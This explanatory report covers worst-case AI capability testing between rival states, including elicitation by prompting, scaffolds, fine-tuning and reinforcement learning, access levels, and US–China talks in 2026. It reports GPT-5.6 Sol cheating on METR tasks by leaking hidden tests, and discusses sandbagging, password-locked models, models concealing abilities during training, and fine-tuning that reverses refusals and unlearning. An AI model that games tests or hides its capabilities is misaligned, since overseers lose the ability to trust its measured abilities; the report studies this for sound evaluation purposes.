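# Worst-case AI capability testing between rival states: access to weights, secret elicitation methods, and test designs that protect both

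## What is a worst-case test, and why would rival states want one?

A worst-case test measures what an AI model can do when a skilled, well-funded actor tries to draw out a dangerous capability. Governments worry about capabilities such as breaking into computer networks and helping someone build a biological weapon. If two rival states agreed to forbid models above a certain level of such a capability, each would need to check whether the other's models stayed below that level. Simply asking a model questions and grading its answers can give a badly wrong result.

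A model consists mainly of its weights, a long list of numbers (hundreds of billions in many large models) that the developer's computers adjust during training until the outputs are good enough. The weights sit in files that people can copy like any others. Anyone with a copy can run the model without asking the developer. They can also alter it, usually by fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can make a model better at one kind of task, or remove a behavior the developer gave it on purpose, such as refusing dangerous requests.

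Nobody can yet determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, so testers have to get the model to perform, which they call elicitation. Elicitation begins with better-worded prompts. More ambitious teams build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, a memory and repeated attempts at a task, and the most ambitious also fine-tune the model.

### One model, two scores

A treaty might forbid any model that can score 60 or more out of 100 on an agreed set of network-intrusion tasks. A rule like this, which takes effect when testers show that a model has a stated capability, is a capability trigger. Suppose a model scores 40 with plain prompting. A second team then fine-tunes it on a few thousand worked solutions to similar problems, and it scores 70 on the same tasks.

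Both scores are correct. The 40 comes from a typical-use test and describes roughly what an ordinary user would get, which helps a company decide whether to sell the model. The 70 comes from a worst-case test. A treaty has to use the 70 because the host state (the state whose model is being tested) has far more resources than an ordinary user. It has the weights or can get them from its own companies, along with the engineers who built the model, and it can take as much time as it likes. If the model could help shut down a rival's power grid, those engineers would be the ones to make it do so. Thieves who copied the weights could also fine-tune them.

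The second team's score will sometimes reflect its own success in teaching the model to break into networks. With enough further training, almost any model becomes dangerous, so a treaty that counted every score reachable by any amount of training would forbid almost every model. A sensible fix is to limit the effort allowed in the test. The trigger could be a score of 60 or more, reached with at most 1 per cent of the computing power used in the original training and at most six months' work by ten specialists. (These figures, like the scores, are invented.) The trigger would then depend on how little further work would give the model the dangerous capability, which is what a rival would want to know.

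Once the budget is set, high scores are much more informative than low ones. Let *C* be the highest score that any method within the budget could get out of the model, and *T* the highest score that the testers actually got. Apart from luck in the marking, *T* ≤ *C*. A result of *T* = 70 therefore proves that *C* is above 60 and the model has crossed the trigger. A result of *T* = 40 proves only that *C* is at least 40, so it could be 45 or 70. High scores can also mislead, for instance if the test questions leaked into the training data and the model is reciting answers, but testers can write fresh questions and see whether the score holds up. The only remedy for a doubtful low score is to try harder, and testers have no clear sign that they have tried everything. Testing that brings out less than the model can do is called under-elicitation.

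This is also why two rivals could not just test their own models and swap results. A host with an inexperienced team might report 40 in good faith, but a host that knew about the 70 might report 40 too, and the other government could not tell the two reports apart. The developer could also make the model do badly on the test, and a capable model might do so without instruction. Testers call both sandbagging. So the testing state, meaning the rival that runs, watches or checks the test, will want its own specialists involved, or at least some evidence that competent people made a serious attempt.

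An honest host also has reasons to want a worst-case test. If its model can score no higher than 45, a suspicious rival has little reason to take its word for that, and may speed up its own programme because it imagines the score is 70. A model that can do serious damage is also a danger to other states even if its owner means well, since the owner may lose control of it or a thief may steal the weights. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists several concerns that the United States and China share, including attacks on infrastructure, bioweapons and AI agents (models that carry out tasks online by themselves) that slip out of control.

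### What the test costs each side

The testing state needs deep access to the model and strong methods to get a credible answer. But the host state loses secrets by granting that access, and the testing state loses its own by using those methods.

Getting the 70 required changing the model's weights. The host could give the testers a copy to take home and fine-tune in private, but it would then have given its rival the product of a very expensive training run, with no way to take it back. Access ranges from AL1 (inputs and outputs only) through AL2 (some of the internals, or fine-tuning) to AL3 (full weights and documentation). Losing the model is only the most obvious of several reasons for a host to refuse the deeper levels.

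In the other arrangement, the host keeps the weights and runs a fine-tuning service on its own machines, and the testers send in their training examples and settings. This exposes the testers, because their few thousand worked solutions pass through the host's hardware. Those examples, and the know-how behind them, raised someone else's model from 40 to 70 and would presumably do something similar for the host's next model. Methods that bring out a capability so that inspectors can measure it cannot be cleanly separated from methods that make a model more capable, so a state that brings its best methods to the test may strengthen the rival it came to check.

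Both sides could protect themselves by settling for a shallow test, with plain prompts sent over a network connection. This would put few of their secrets at risk, but it would return the 40 and leave the rival about as suspicious as before. Having each state test the other's models does not remove the difficulty either, because each would then be the host in one test and the tester in the other, with two sets of secrets to lose.

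### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have no agreement with a capability trigger, and their talks on AI have so far dealt with easier things. The two governments held their first official talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year they agreed on a principle, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which gave neither side anything to inspect. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats that statement as the forerunner of this year's language about keeping AI under human control.

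The subject came up again around President Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. An assessment by a Fudan University research centre (2026) credits the visit with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, but the concrete results were in other areas. A new Board of Trade appears to deal in "non-sensitive goods", which the Council on Foreign Relations, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, interprets as excluding AI and advanced chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington felt able to talk "because we are in the lead", as quoted in *China Economy* (2026).

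The September round produced more. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States followed on 23–25 September. The seventh item on the official Chinese list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), is a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published much the same terms, but wrote "super intelligence" wherever Beijing wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in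 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

That gap matters for anyone who wants a capability trigger. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. His example of an incident was an AI agent getting into another country's websites without permission. A threshold for what a model could do if someone tried hard enough is much harder to define, because it has to cover things that haven't happened. War on the Rocks describes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that they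 include no means of verification or enforcement.

Testing entered the public record on 10 November 2026, when Bessent said in prepared remarks in New York that the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was stating only the US government's expectation that the two sides would talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP before the next summit that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

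Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Xinhua reporters Yang and Wang (2026) report that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. They also report that Trump named superintelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as a field for cooperation. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole rather than for AI specifically, and the account does not mention testing. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not got into definitions, which a capability trigger requires.

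Trump and Bessent described other results only in spoken remarks. Trump told a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safeguards, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, a Polish report on his remarks. On the same day, Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. He added that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. Trump had also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI during the Shenzhen visit, which seems hard to reconcile with letting Chinese inspectors fine-tune an American model.

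Exchanging best practices is a much smaller step than testing each other's models. American and Chinese officials might each explain how long before release their testers receive a model and what kinds of task they set, and each side would then test its own models. In the invented case, the host might learn that a serious test includes fine-tuning, but its rival would not learn that the model had scored 70 and could not check a claim that it had scored 40. The exchange could still be useful, because two governments that mean different things by "tested" will never agree on a trigger. But both sides will probably withhold their most valuable practice, the elicitation methods that raise a score from 40 to 70.

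As of late November 2026, neither government had announced that it would test the other's models or let the other test its own. The two presidents may have another chance to discuss this in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where The Straits Times expected them to meet for the fourth time this year.

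## How much does a test's result depend on weight access and effort?

Testers of real models regularly see gaps as large as the one between the invented scores of 40 and 70. Some come from fine-tuning, and others from changing the surrounding software without changing the weights. Elicitation methods can be roughly ranked, from those that need only black-box access, which means sending the model text and reading what comes back, to those that need some way of changing the weights.

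### Prompts, worked examples and repeated attempts

A better prompt changes the text that the model has to continue. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on model training, gives the example of a model that has completed only its first and longest round of training. When asked for the capital of France, it may reply with a question about the capital of Germany, because it has learned only to continue a pattern. Later training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, but the wording of the prompt still matters. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

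Testers can also put a few solved problems in the prompt before the real one. The model picks up the format and standard of work they want, but the effect lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt. A developer can train a model to ignore such examples. In one experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues taught a model to answer multiple-choice questions badly even when the prompt contained a correct worked example, so a model that ignores good examples may still have the skill.

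The next step up in effort is to repeat the task. A model's output is partly random, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 1 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each attempt therefore has a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once in 100 attempts.

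Repeated attempts only help someone who can recognise a success. An intruder can tell when a break-in has worked, but a novice with a failed laboratory culture can't tell which of a hundred suggestions is right. OpenAI's researchers saw both cases when they tested gpt-oss shortly before the company published its weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that 367 attempts per task would bring the success rate to 75 per cent on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. On biology questions, they had many copies of the model vote on the answer, but this didn't change the score. They also note that hundreds of attempts are practical against a copy of some software on the attacker's own machine, but would probably deter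 an attacker who wants to go unnoticed on a live network.

All of this works with black-box access, which some researchers consider a sensible place to start. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an audit. It carries less risk than deeper access, and its results show how the system would behave in practice. That is a good argument for a test of typical use, but a weaker one when the concern is a government that can alter the model.

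### Same weights, different software

Scaffolds let a model act, see the result and act again, whereas a bare prompt gets a single reply. They require access only to the model's inputs and outputs, though the best ones rely on features of the developer's own service.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of small puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness (ARC Prize's word for a scaffold) and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The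 Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses a long conversation when it no longer fits.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much thinking the model does before it replies. The full results separate the two effects:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
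| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort, the gap is 36 points at the top setting and 80 points at "low". The gap comes from differences in memory, a problem OpenAI had already traced with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. With its reasoning retained and old messages summarised, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize published the Astra figures itself, and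 they show a bigger jump.

The better harness, the Provider Adapter, also cost less to run. At the top effort setting, its run cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the Standard run. A rival that had stolen or borrowed a complete copy of Astra's weights but used a generic scaffold might well have measured something near the lower Standard score, because it would have lacked knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models to use their memory.

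In other tests, the result depends on how much the tester spends. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI security, studied the effect of letting a model run for longer. They measured effort in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. About 8 per cent of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some took 50 million. A tester who stopped at 1 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises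 a briefing in which AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The way a test is marked can change its result, even when the model, scaffold and budget are fixed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, so METR (2026) obtained three very different time horizons from one set of runs, depending on how it marked the cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

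METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

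A worst-case test makes the choice harder still. If the capability being tested is breaking into computers, extracting hidden code from the test environment is some evidence of that capability, and scoring the run as a failure discards that evidence. But the run doesn't show that the model could have finished the long task without cheating, so 270 hours is hardly right either. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so two competent teams could get different cheating rates from the same weights.

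METR had access through OpenAI's service to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. It doesn't list fine-tuning, so the model may be more capable than all three numbers show, by an unknown amount. To conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, but a rival government would be very unlikely to accept the developer's own scores.

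### Training on demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning, testers show the model tasks paired with good answers and adjust its weights until it imitates those answers. The change lasts, unlike the effect of examples in a prompt. Testers need either the weights or a fine-tuning service that accepts their training data.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors deeper access to models. At the time, outside auditors of the leading commercial models mostly had to work with only inputs and outputs. The paper sorts testing techniques by the access each one needs. Fixed question sets and hand-written attacks need only this black-box access. Deeper access is needed for fine-tuning and for attacks that use gradients, the internal signals that show which small change would push an output up or down. The paper argues for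 fine-tuning access because models learn harmful knowledge from internet text, developers then train them not to show it, and fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can bring it back.

The paper is a survey, and it leaves open how well fine-tuning recovers a hidden skill. This is hard to measure because testers don't normally know how much skill is there to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the skill themselves. They trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the lost performance without the password. They knew what full recovery would look like because they had the models' score with the password.

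On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred. Demonstrations from a mediocre model left the score well short of what the model reached with the password on several tasks, however many the researchers used. This is a problem for a tester whose target model is better at the task than any available expert, because nobody can then write good enough demonstrations.

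These models were built with hidden skills, and a real model's skills might be hidden less neatly. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closer to real practice by studying unlearning, the methods developers use to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to the hazardous biology knowledge of a small open model, Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They then tested the resulting models with five attacks that changed only the input and six that changed the model's weights or internal signals.

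Before unlearning, the model answered 70 per cent of the hazardous biology questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method cut this to 26 per cent, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised the score only to 28 per cent, while the best attack on the model itself raised it to 66. A black-box tester would therefore have reported that the model had almost no knowledge of the subject. Fine-tuning could undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

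### Reinforcement learning

At the highest level of access and effort, testers let the model attempt tasks instead of giving it answers, have a program check the outcomes, and adjust the weights to make whatever succeeded more likely. In principle, this can take a model past its human teachers. It also requires the most from the host, because the tester has to run thousands of attempts, score them by its own rules, and update the weights repeatedly.

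Reinforcement learning fails when the model never succeeds, because there is nothing to reinforce. If one attempt in 100,000 works, a run of 10,000 attempts has a nine in ten chance of containing no success at all. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this problem with their locked models. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill on coding but did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever produced good solutions. It failed with a model that output random words.

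A small November 2026 study, *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg), shows a similar contrast between training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Sagtani and Garg built 1,877 artificial tasks in which a model has to diagnose why a training run failed. The untrained model scored 0.311 on the harder tasks. Training on 1,200 demonstrations brought the score to 0.785, while fifteen steps of reinforcement learning on the untrained model brought it to 0.314. Fifteen steps is a very short run, though, and a government would train for longer.

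The gpt-oss study is the most serious published attempt at a worst-case test by a leading developer. To simulate an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, Wallace and colleagues trained the model using OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods. First they rewarded it for complying with dangerous requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it on a mixture of expert material, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

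The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. The fine-tuned version remained worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The cybersecurity scores barely changed, and the small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Supervised fine-tuning and some extra sampling methods added at most four percentage points.

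Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to what had limited the model in each field. In biology, most of the gain came from ending refusals and from the browser. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. It failed there because of general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time and giving up on promising approaches, which its original training had already targeted heavily. A large gap between typical use and the worst case is therefore most likely where the developer has suppressed a capability. If the model lacks the skill, even a strong team may achieve little improvement.

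The results call for some caution because OpenAI was testing its own product and used them in deciding to release it. Its researchers say they may have underestimated the model's maximum capability. Their training dataset was fairly small, their scaffolds were basic, and they didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A model that recognises what is going on may also conceal its abilities throughout reinforcement learning, a risk that *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines in a simulated version of the gpt-oss biology test.

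### Does fine-tuning reveal a skill or teach it?

A host whose model scored 70 after fine-tuning could fairly object that the testers taught it the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model *exhibits* a capability if it performs well on a representative set of tasks, and *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the skill itself, so it may tell a model to translate like a professional but may not include a French–English dictionary. Testers can likewise check whether training examples teach the model a skill or only get it to use one it already has.

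In the password experiments, the demonstrations mostly drew out abilities the models already had. A single demonstration could unlock programming, which is too little to teach it. Training on one subject also unlocked others that the demonstrations didn't cover, in some cases even when the researchers had locked those under a different password. And locked models trained on a mediocre model's answers ended up outperforming it, so the extra ability must have already been there.

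The unlearning results are harder to interpret because Che and colleagues' strongest attacks fine-tuned on biology papers, in some cases from the same collection as the material targeted for unlearning, so the training text did contain relevant knowledge. Still, sixteen steps is very little training for learning a field. Sagtani and Garg's result looks more like teaching, because their tasks came from 30 templates and a model that sees 1,200 solved cases has a good chance of learning the templates.

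*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares how models perform on mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solve more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the original models catch up and then solve more when allowed tens or hundreds. On these tests, at least, the training seems to have helped the models produce, in fewer attempts, answers they could already produce. This doesn't settle whether the same is true of longer training runs or other fields, and Greenblatt and colleagues accept that very large fine-tuning runs do teach new capabilities.

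The dispute matters less if the trigger includes an effort budget, because the budget limits further training whether the skill was latent or absent. If the host suspects that the model learned the skill entirely from the examples, the testers could fine-tune a much weaker model on the same data. If that model's score also jumps to 70, the result supports the host's suspicion, although both governments would then have learned that the training data is itself dangerous.

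### Is a fine-tuning service as good as the weights?

The host would much rather offer access through a service than hand over the weights. How much a tester loses by this depends on what the service allows, and published classifications don't quite agree on where fine-tuning belongs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning on the tester's own data in the middle of its AL1 to AL3 scale, as grey-box access. It puts fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that defines what counts as a mistake during training, under full white-box access. Casper and colleagues had earlier placed all fine-tuning either at the top or just below it, under "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any procedure on the model through a service but not copy the weights.

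Even a basic service that takes in a file of examples and returns a tuned model allows quite strong elicitation. Che and colleagues cite an earlier result in which ten examples were enough to break the refusals of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune this way. Such a service would also have been enough for the single-demonstration recoveries in the password experiments. But the host must not filter the examples. Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning, and a service that rejects dangerous training data would block the very test that a rival wants to run.

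The gpt-oss training could not be done through such a service, because it needed a browser or a command line inside the training loop and rewards designed by the researchers. A de facto white-box service could provide all that, but Casper and colleagues describe building a comprehensive, flexible and secure one as an open research problem. Testers who hold the weights can also tamper with the model's internal signals, as Che and colleagues did, and can continue testing for as long as their own computing power allows.

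None of these studies had the same team test the same model both ways on the same budget, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. It may be small for suppressed skills, which come back after a handful of examples. It is probably larger where testers have to build the skill over a long training run. The gpt-oss result suggests that weights alone may add less than expected. OpenAI had the weights, the original engineers and the original training software, and still found almost nothing extra in cybersecurity.

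### Why a low score never settles the matter

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities, but not upper bounds. Charnock and colleagues say fine-tuning gives "a more reliable upper-bound on capability estimates". The two claims are compatible because they refer to different upper bounds.

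Let *P* be the highest score that any prompt could get from the unmodified model. As before, *C* is the best score possible within the budget, and *T* is the score the testers actually got, here by fine-tuning. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning usually beat the best available input attack, so *T* is a fair estimate of an upper limit on *P*. Roughly, *P* ≤ *T* ≤ *C*, though *P* ≤ *T* is only a pattern. It failed on their original Llama model, where the best input attack reached 75 per cent and the best tampering attack reached 71 per cent.

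A company that will sell its model only through a website can be somewhat reassured by *T*, since its customers can't exceed *P*. A state that holds the weights can reach *C*, and the fine-tuned score is only a lower bound on *C*.

Testers can't rule out a higher score by trying every prompt and fine-tuning setup, because there are too many. Che and colleagues note that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Fine-tuning adds every possible choice of training examples and settings. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries to a black-box system can guarantee anything about how it will respond to other queries.

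In practice, testers reasonably add effort and check whether the score levels off. Flat curves under several unrelated methods, like those for gpt-oss in cybersecurity, are better evidence than one low score. But a curve can level off because of the method. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5, 38.6, 54.8, 59.3 and 62.7 as effort rose from "low", with shrinking gains. A tester with only those scores would probably have put the ceiling in the sixties, but Astra's lowest score with the other harness was 96.7.

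Casper and colleagues see one other way to get evidence that a capability is missing, which is to understand the computations inside a model well enough to predict how it will act across broad classes of inputs. This method would require full access to the weights. When they wrote, researchers had thoroughly explained only networks that do simple tasks.

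## What access have developers given government testers?

Governments have tested leading AI models before release since 2024, but no public record shows them examining the internals of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. Charnock and colleagues surveyed the published evaluation reports and concluded in January 2026 that outside testers had not yet tried full internal access on any closed model. Researchers had done such work only on models whose weights anyone can download.

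### The three access levels

Each level of Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 scale combines how much of the model testers can access, how much the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have for testing.

At AL1, testers send the model text and read its replies, but they get much more access than a paying customer. They use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests. They can switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. They can also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it replies. The developer tells them which topics it left out of the training data and summarizes its own test results.

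AL1 is often enough to tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to answer. A model that gives no useful answer about a pathogen may know nothing about it or may be refusing, and testing the helpful-only version rules out refusal. AL1 would probably have revealed a good part of the biology gain in OpenAI's gpt-oss test without any fine-tuning. AL1 testers would have less success recovering knowledge that a developer had tried to delete, just as Che and colleagues' input attacks were less successful against the best unlearning method.

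AL2 adds unfiltered fine-tuning on the testers' own data. It also adds log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. These help testers detect rare answers. If a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, but the log-probabilities would show its probability on the first attempt.

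At AL3, testers can read and change the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They can also write their own loss function, which they would need for many kinds of reinforcement learning. Activations may help expose sandbagging, because they may differ between a model that is withholding an answer and one that can't produce it. The developer also provides its full internal test reports and a detailed account of its training data. Charnock and colleagues allow at least 20 working days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3.

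AL3 does not have to mean a copy of the weights, because testers could work through a service or at the developer's offices. But there is a second version of the scale, in which AL3 does include the weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adapted it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and drew several of the lines in different places:

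| What the tester gets | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | AL1 | AL1 |
| Raw chain of thought | AL1 | AL2 |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | AL1 | AL2 |
| Log-probabilities | AL2 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning on the tester's own data | AL2 | AL2 |
| The weights themselves | Not listed | AL3 |

Two governments that agreed on "AL1 access" could therefore disagree about whether the testers may read the model's reasoning. A treaty would do better to list each permission.

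Both papers also consider testers friendlier than a rival state. The RUSI report, which Google supported, covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for companies today because existing safeguards can deal with most of the remaining risk. Those safeguards include non-disclosure agreements, which offer little protection against a foreign government.

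### What governments have tested

The American and British institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, began by testing models jointly. In December 2024 they published a joint test of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which they had examined before its release. Its findings about the model's abilities are now of historical interest. The British institute took its present name, AISI, in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, this autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

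In 2025 the two institutes worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the companies' safeguards, including those on ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that both companies gave "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers received several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers (filters trained from a written set of rules), along with known weaknesses, content policies and the filters' scores for individual messages.

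The testers had deep access, but mostly to the safeguards around the models. They were looking for ways past these safeguards so that the companies could fix the weaknesses. A capability trigger concerns what a model can do once its owner has removed the safeguards, and detailed knowledge of the filters does little to help measure that.

Testers have also had little time. AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while Charnock and colleagues treat 20 working days as a minimum. In a week, testers can run their existing question sets and scaffolds, but they can hardly build new ones for an unfamiliar model or repeat runs that went wrong.

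Developers frequently gave CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). This is the clearest public statement about safeguards, and it came in May 2026, when CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The article also reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with specialists from other government agencies taking part. CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in force in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

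AISI's best-known tests of 2026 were of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that the institute had tested Astra before its release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers were off for those tests. In October, AISI was also testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a speech by the British AI minister covered in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

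In the table below, "not stated" means that the sources in the last column do not say.

| Date | What was tested | Tester | Safeguards off? | Raw reasoning visible? | Fine-tuning or weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (published) | OpenAI o1 | US and UK institutes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Charnock and colleagues |
| 2025 | OpenAI's safeguards, including ChatGPT agent's | CAISI and AISI | Not stated; safeguard details shared | Not stated | Not stated | AISI |
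| 2025 | Anthropic's safeguards | CAISI and AISI | Not stated; several versions of the filters shared | Not stated | Not stated | Charnock and colleagues |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Charnock and colleagues |
| Up to May 2026 | More than 40 evaluations, models mostly unnamed | CAISI | Frequently reduced or removed | Not stated | Not stated | Edwards |
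| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | ITPro, which implies the test without describing it |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Cybersecurity classifiers off | Not stated | Not stated | ITPro; The Next Web |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The Indian Express |

The column on fine-tuning and weights is entirely empty, though governments may have had more access than these accounts mention, particularly in classified settings. Charnock and colleagues say that companies have offered outsiders fine-tuning on custom data, but don't name a government that received it. Testers can sometimes publish the terms of their access, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

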